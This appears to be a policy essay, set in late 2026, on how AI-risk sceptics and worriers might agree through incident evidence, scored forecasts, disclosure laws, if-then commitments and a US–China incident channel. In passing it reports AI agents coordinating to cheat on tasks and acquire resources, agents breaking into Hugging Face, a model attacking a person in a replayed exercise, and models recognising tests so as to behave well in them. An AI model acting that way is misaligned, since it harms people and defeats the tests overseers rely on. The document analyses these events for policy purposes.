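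It is hard to tell whether the incidents changed many minds. The leaders of several AI companies supported a slowdown in September, but more than 1,100 employees had signed the letter on pacing AI by 28 July, before most people knew what had happened at OpenAI. Anthropic had finished one of its large public polls months earlier, and the other mainly asked what people expected AI to be able to do. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) mentions a recent rise in interest and concern. Painter is well placed to notice a rise, but he was giving his impression rather than a measurement.

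#### Whether a warning unites people

Some people hope a frightening but survivable incident will convince others that the risk is real when argument can't. An incident has a date and identifiable victims, leaves evidence investigators can examine, and makes inaction harder for politicians to defend. Nuclear history offers some support, since the Cuban missile crisis and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme both pushed governments to act.

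This hope can lead to an uncomfortable argument, described by Halberstadt (2026) in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, that making today's models better behaved reduces the chance of a warning that would prompt people to pause AI research. Anyone who acted on this argument would accept real harm now in the hope of a political reaction that might never come. Halberstadt doesn't think the argument should stop people from taking safety jobs at AI companies.

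The main reason for doubt is that an incident usually has several causes, and each side can choose the one that fits its views. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and presents the summer's events as a step towards the disaster predicted in the book of the same name. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents involving its own models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. A critic discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company later retreated from this position. Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

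Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose team relied on an open-weight model for its defence, still thought control by a few companies and countries was the greater danger. The incidents therefore gave different groups reasons to stop building such models, to set up tests more carefully, or to publish more open-weight models. All three groups may be right about a cause, so they can agree that something went wrong and still disagree on what to do.

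An incident that does little damage is easy to dismiss, and one large enough to convince everybody might be the catastrophe that the warning was supposed to prevent.

Investigators can learn more from an incident by rerunning it as an experiment. One innocent explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour was that it thought everyone in the exercise was simulated. AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, but the model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The replay counts against the innocent explanation, although the model may not have believed what AISI told it.

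Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Both teams are expert and have access to the same behaviour, and neither doubts that the original incident was serious. If they can't agree on what it means, people who know about it only from news reports are even less likely to agree.

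### Forecasts with a public record

Forecasts can help opponents agree if one side keeps being right. Forecasters have to give the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a fixed date, and somebody has to check whether it did. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

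For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and specialists gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' squared error is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the specialists' is 0.84. Lower scores are better, so the specialists did a little better, though both groups did badly. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so a fair comparison averages the scores over many questions.

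The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, they should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters who exaggerate can therefore expect a worse score, even if exaggerating might gain them attention as commentators.

A scoring rule can't directly settle who is right about catastrophe. Suppose the worried group's 20% chance by 2100 is spread evenly over the period. That is about 0.3% a year, so the worried group would put the chance of no catastrophe in the next five years at 98.5%, and the sceptics would put it at almost 100%. We would therefore learn almost nothing about which group is right from five years without a catastrophe, and if one did happen, there might be nobody left to score the forecasts. Forecasters have to be scored on nearer events instead, such as how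 fast AI improves.

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, made forecasts of this kind much easier to check. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

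Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, so the change does not prove that the group's forecasts are worthless. The public record lets readers see how far the group moved and judge its reasons. It should also stop the group from quietly dropping its old forecasts, which people can still score. The main reason for this change was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that even people with inside access find such estimates hard to make, so other forecasters could reasonably move less.

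We could learn more from the result of the first new forecast than from the second. If "probably" means 70%, the first will score 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so a miss would count heavily against the group. The second will score between 0.12 and 0.42 whatever happens, because a forecast close to 50% can't be very wrong. The exception for a "substantial" slowdown could also cause disputes. Anthropic has already delayed some training, and the group needs to define "substantial" before 2027 ends if its critics are to accept the result.

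By 2028 the record should at least help test the first of the four claims, that very capable AI is coming soon. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a roughly similar milestone in 2050. The panel will have been badly wrong if AI can beat top experts at almost everything by 2028, while the AI Futures Project will have lost much of its credibility if AI is still nowhere near that. But neither result would show how likely such systems are to escape control. If the worried forecasters are right, the dangerous systems will already exist by the time governments have confirmation.

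### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on the risk

People can agree on what to do about a risk without first agreeing on how large it is. In November 2026, Herd and cousin_it debated whether people who fear AI should put their effort into aligning it or slowing it down (*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*). They describe exchanging statements in private and revising them in response to each other until both were ready to publish. They convinced each other on many points and ended up much closer together. This was one friendly exchange between people who already thought AI was dangerous, so a sceptic might not have moved. But they were arguing about what to do, and people may have more room to compromise on that than on a probability.

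Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and some measure would reduce its chance by a tenth. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.12% should be willing to pay up to $1.2 billion for the measure. Someone who puts it at 20% should be willing to pay up to $200 billion. The two can agree on any such measure that costs less than $1.2 billion without either changing their mind about the risk, and many inspections, tests and emergency plans would cost less than that. They will go on disagreeing about far more expensive measures, such as a long halt to frontier training, until they settle how likely the catastrophe is.

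Measures that produce better evidence should be among the easiest to agree on, because each side expects the evidence to prove it right. A sceptic who thinks the July incidents were engineering mistakes has good reason to want full public accounts of the next ones, and so does someone who thinks they were early signs of losing control. AI companies would probably object most strongly, because they might have to reveal trade secrets and could be sued over what they disclosed.

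## What governments can do before there is agreement

Sceptics and worried people may both want better evidence, but governments have to decide what to do before it arrives. Bengio and colleagues wrote their assessment to help with this "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

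### Acting too early and waiting too long

The European Union nearly made the first mistake. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but none for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on such models before they passed the act in 2024. If they had finished sooner, Europe would have had a detailed law that did not cover the most important systems. Such a law is hard to replace, because companies hire staff and design products around it and officials come to depend on it.

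Research on biological weapons illustrates the second mistake. The laboratory trial with 153 novices tested models from mid-2025, and its results came out in early 2026. If open-weight models trailed by their usual four months or so, anyone could by then download models as good as those in the trial. The trial found no large effect, but if it had, the results would have come too late to keep equally capable models out of circulation.

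In 2025 two groups of researchers argued about how much evidence governments should wait for. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) want policy to rest on credible evidence. They also want governments to get that evidence sooner by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety work, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who probe the models.

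Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more suspicious of calls for evidence. Tobacco companies spent decades asking for more research on smoking, and a high standard of proof can protect an industry from regulation in the same way. The AI companies that a law would regulate hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Casper and his co-authors conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence. They list 15 objectives for this, including registers of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

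Both groups want rules that make companies reveal more, so their positions are closer than the titles suggest. METR's experience supports Casper's concern about who holds the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. But disclosure rules help only with dangers that give some warning. If a system could behave well in every test and then cause a catastrophe, a government would not learn of the danger from companies' reports until it was too late.

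### What a cautious sceptic would pay for

A measure is worth its cost when

probability of the catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost.

If a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of losing 100,000 units, it is worth up to 10 units to someone who puts the probability of that loss at 0.1%, and up to 2,000 to someone who puts it at 20%. They could both support a measure that costs less than 10 units.

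The formula leaves out side effects, which matter most to the sceptic. Suppose a measure that costs 8 units also delays useful medical software, which does another 5 units of harm. At a total of 13, the measure is no longer worthwhile to the sceptic, but it is still well worth it to the worried person, who may not notice the difference. People who are sure of a danger therefore tend to be careless about side effects, which loses them allies.

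It also leaves out how hard a decision is to reverse. If a rule costs 5 units a year and turns out to be useless, a government that drops it after a year has wasted 5 units, but one that is stuck with it for a decade has wasted 50. But waiting a year to control a dangerous model may remove the chance to control it at all.

People also disagree about the size of the loss, so two people who agree on the probability can still vote differently. Someone who counts all the future generations that an extinction would prevent might put the loss at 100 million units. Even at a probability of 0.1%, that person should give up as much as 10,000 units, five times as much as the worried person who puts the loss at only 100,000.

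The estimate of how much risk a rule would remove is often the least reliable number in the calculation. A rule that applies only to careful companies, or only to models that nobody can download, might remove a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth. It would then be worth at most 1 unit to the sceptic.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Laws in California and the EU already require some AI developers to describe their precautions and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's rules apply to developers of any size whose general-purpose models may pose a "systemic risk".

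| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Training compute that triggers the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm |
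| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws mostly leave developers free to build what they like, so they impose little burden by the standard of the formula. SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, which gives the state another source of information if a company does not disclose it.

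A reporting law fails if its definitions leave out the incidents people most need to hear about. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could argue for a long time about whether the July break-in qualified. The EU's code is broader here because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt.

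The compute thresholds can miss capable models that were trained with less compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts it over the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3.2 is a much better model and anyone can download it, but it took only about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold and more than 20 times below the American ones. Compute thresholds are therefore better suited to covering whichever models are at the frontier than to covering every model above a fixed level of capability. The European Commission can still use other criteria to designate a model that falls below its threshold.

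Companies also have reason to report as little as possible if their reports can be used against them in court. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through a reporting system run by NASA, which removes names from pilots' reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar arrangement for AI would produce more reports of near misses. It would have to exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, because otherwise companies would use it to escape responsibility.

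### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event appears. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to secure the weights and show that its safeguards work, or delay the release.

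Conditional promises appeal to people who disagree because each expects something different to happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, a finding that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. With the numbers above, this sceptic should pay up to 10 units for a measure today but up to 100 after the finding. The sceptic should therefore reject a measure costing 80 units today, but can sensibly promise to support it if the finding comes. Sceptics gave the finding a 1% chance, so they would expect the promise to cost them less than one unit on average.

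At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks setting out commitments of this kind. Several also released new models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The commitments are meant to work this way, with companies acting before there is proof of harm.

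But the companies wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results themselves, so Anthropic and METR could still disagree about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. A promise to add safeguards also gives much less protection when it comes from an open-weight developer such as Zhipu, one of the Seoul signatories, because users can remove the safeguards.

A government can fix some of these faults by writing the condition into law, having a public institute run the test, and stating what happens if the condition is met. These steps don't solve the problem of a condition that is hard to measure. If a dangerous model can recognise a test and behave well during it, the test may never show that the condition has been met, and the agreed response won't be triggered.

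### Testing before release in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that lets the government access certain AI models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed the leading AI companies a framework for the tests. Unnamed people familiar with the framework told American media that it excludes American open-weight models, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Under the framework, developers voluntarily submit closed American models that show "state-of-the-art" hacking ability on benchmarks.

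The exemption covers the models that most need testing before release. A company can repair or withdraw a closed model after its release, but a test can keep an open-weight model from spreading only if it happens before the weights are published. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December, would be exempt unless officials changed their minds. Xinhua adds that exempt models might be reviewed later if their capabilities made a breakthrough, but by then the weights would be public.

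The exemption does serve another American aim, giving the world an alternative to Chinese open models, because a delay or leak during testing might deter American developers from publishing at all. A confidential test lasting a week or two would avoid most of that risk, and Z.ai's two-week pause suggests that an open-weight developer can tolerate a delay of that length.

It is doubtful that the reviews are really voluntary. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes them as only nominally voluntary, and some people in the industry think it risky to release a model without one. Companies remember that the Commerce Department's licence demand led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Such pressure can produce quick cooperation, but a company can't easily appeal against an informal demand, and a later president can drop the arrangement.

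The White House did not intend to publish the framework. Companies and officials reportedly read "state-of-the-art" differently, and outsiders can't check who is right. It makes sense to keep the details of a hacking test secret, since attackers could learn from them, but not to hide which models qualify or what happens if one fails. Hiding those rules wastes most of the evidence the reviews could provide. According to Hess, a separate draft order for a public-private body to supervise releases had stalled by late August.

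### Three proposals in Congress

An act of Congress would be harder to undo than an executive order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep theirs.

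- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It comes closest to a law for gathering evidence, although the power to block a model goes further than that.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is safer if the regulator has good tests and arbitrary if it doesn't.
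- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address loss of control, because its evaluators could see models that companies use internally and haven't released. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent average rate, the price of a given AI capability falls about 47-fold in that time, and open-weight models take several months less than that to catch up with the frontier. Congress could shorten the delay for the cheapest measures, such as incident reports, and keep the 18 months for those that need new staff and laboratories.

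None of the three bills is likely to pass soon. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, which should help Trahan and Schiff, who are both Democrats. Their bills would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and he opposes rules that he thinks would make the United States lose its lead.

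Like any national law, all three would also fail to stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. The power to block a model is therefore strongest over closed American models, which the August reviews already cover.

### Paying for verification before there is a treaty

Before governments decide whether they want an AI agreement, they can develop network taps and other technology for verifying compliance, so that the technology is ready if a crisis makes them willing to sign.

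The cost formula gives a rough estimate of what this is worth. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the United States and China will agree to limits on frontier AI, and that the agreement would halve the risk but is impossible without the technology. Paying for the technology then removes, on average, about 2.5% of the risk. The sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.1%, should spend up to 2.5 units, and the worried person, who puts it at 20%, should spend up to 500. If the loss of 100,000 units stands for $10 trillion, each unit is $100 million, so even the sceptic should support a programme of up to $250 million.

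The 5% is only a guess, close to the lower end of the odds given in Plan A. But part of the spending would be useful even without an agreement, because equipment that records what leaves a data centre can also help a company notice somebody stealing its model weights.

The money would be wasted if each government tested the equipment only in its own data centres. Chinese and American officials have no reason to trust a tap built by the other country that they have never taken apart. Joint tests of the kind Daley proposes would avoid this, and could start on a small cluster with nothing valuable on it. Politicians may also treat a research programme as a substitute for deciding what to verify.

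### The US–China dialogue

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not set one up (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September, Bessent gave the dialogue a practical purpose by proposing that each country notify the other of AI incidents, though he did not explain how the system would work. The talks left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which made them easier to hold but excluded the subject China most wants to discuss.

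The two governments announced the results of their leaders' Washington summit on 26 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same three things and added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's announcement called it artificial intelligence.

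Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the summit did not settle what counts as an incident. It also set no limits on either country's AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Chinese commentators saw the same gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wants China and the United States to define "major risk" and "serious loss of control". They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side doesn't report. 玉渊谭天 argues that without reports, nobody can collect cases and learn how the risk develops. Casper and his co-authors make much the same case for domestic rules.

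On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

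#### The Shenzhen meeting

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than a statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is very hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a decision or just approved what the AI recommended.

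China's foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had both called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

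It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled in the Chinese outlet Caixin, and suggested that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

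#### Whether anyone would use the channel

Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks a notification system could work without trust, since each side only has to admit that it is vulnerable. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 was based on the same idea. But Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and a hotline is useless if officials on the other side are afraid to answer it.

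An AI alert would also be harder to send than a message about a missile. To warn China that a model had escaped during a hacking test, American officials might have to reveal which flaws it had used. They would probably use the channel for incidents that had already reached Chinese systems, and not report near misses at home. An early warning would be more likely if the two governments agreed on a short message that left out technical details and covered, for example, the kind of system affected and whether the danger continues.

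Officials also can't report incidents they don't know about, and in both countries companies run most of the tests in which models have misbehaved. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposal lacks a role for private companies. China has incidents of its own to report, since the German Marshall Fund lists Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that went beyond the intended limits of a safety test. In the US, California's incident reports go to a state emergency office and New York's will go to a state regulator. A federal requirement to report incidents would give US officials information to share through the channel, and China would need an equivalent.

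With little effort, the two governments can make the channel more likely to work by naming the staff, testing the line every week and rehearsing a few invented incidents. A drill would quickly expose disagreements about what counts as a serious incident. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). The channel requires much less than that, so it might survive, but it won't slow anyone's AI development.

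### Objections to acting early

#### Early rules favour large companies

Sacks accuses Anthropic of using regulation against its competitors, and some rules would certainly put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. If complying with a law costs $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends 20%. California and New York avoid most of this disparity by placing the main duties on large developers.

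The exemption leaves a gap, because a small company could build a dangerous model by imitating a stronger one. A better approach is to make the duty depend on how dangerous the model is and have the government pay for a screening test. A start-up whose model passed would have nothing more to do. Public funding would cost taxpayers some money, but it would also keep large companies from writing the test.

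The objection is strongest against a system of approvals, because a company with good lawyers and political connections in Washington can expect quicker answers. Disclosure requirements are the least open to it, since they give small competitors useful information about what the leading companies are doing.

#### Rules cannot reach models that people already have

This is true of any rule that acts through the developer, but governments can collect evidence about downloaded models without the developer's consent. AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 after Zhipu published it. Outside researchers can also study an open-weight model more closely than a closed one.

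Governments can also ask victims of cyberattacks about AI use. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, power companies, hospitals and other essential organisations have to give an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. These duties apply regardless of which AI model, if any, the attacker used. If the forms also included a question about signs of AI use, officials would find out much sooner whether open-weight models were taking over defended networks. Investigators will often be unable to tell which model was involved, so the reports would be more useful for spotting a trend than for assigning blame.

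Such evidence can show governments which defences to pay for, even though it can't help them recall a model that has already been released. Suppose hospital reports showed that most successful attacks came through one kind of unsupported equipment. Replacing that equipment would protect the hospitals from those attacks, whichever model the attackers used.

#### Weak measures replace stronger ones

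A government that has announced a dialogue or a disclosure law may feel that it has done enough. After the partial test ban of 1963, radioactive fallout and public pressure both declined, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of their nuclear tests underground in the decades that followed. By contrast, the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer provided only for research and monitoring, but governments agreed to limits on ozone-depleting chemicals two years later.

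The Vienna Convention kept negotiators working and gave them a way to respond to new findings. The test ban removed the most visible harm but postponed the hardest question without setting a date to settle it. An AI law is more likely to work like the Vienna Convention if it requires someone to review the evidence and propose the next step by a fixed date. SB 53 does this on a small scale by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

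The stronger measure may also have had no chance anyway. People who oppose a modest law because it might weaken support for a halt should be able to show that a halt would otherwise get enough votes, and no government is close to agreeing to one.

#### Expiry dates and triggers

An expiry date limits the harm from a bad early rule, since its supporters have to win the argument again with better evidence. It also makes the rule easier for a sceptic to accept. But legislators can let a good rule lapse by accident. In 2015 Congress passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats, and set it to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025 during a budget dispute, although both parties broadly supported it, and Congress revived it only temporarily six weeks later.

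Legislators can reduce this danger by deciding, for each measure, whether it continues or ends if they do not vote. A cheap reporting duty should continue unless they vote to end it, as the deeper cut in the Montreal Protocol would have done. An expensive or intrusive power, such as blocking a model's release, should end after two or three years unless they vote to keep it. In both cases, the review should come well before the deadline.

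Governments can use triggers to tighten a rule if it becomes too weak for later developments. A good trigger is an event that neither side controls and that an independent body can recognise. Triggers should also loosen a rule if the expected danger doesn't appear. Governments should decide beforehand who will pay for the measure, because a trigger without money or staff only leads to another debate.

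A law could, for instance, require hospital software suppliers to deliver urgent fixes within three days if a public institute found that an open-weight model could take over a network defended by trained staff. If the institute tested the strongest open-weight models every six months for three years and found no such model, the law would expire. Sceptics who expected it to expire unused would have little to lose by voting for it, and suppliers would have a reason to start preparing before the institute published its first result.
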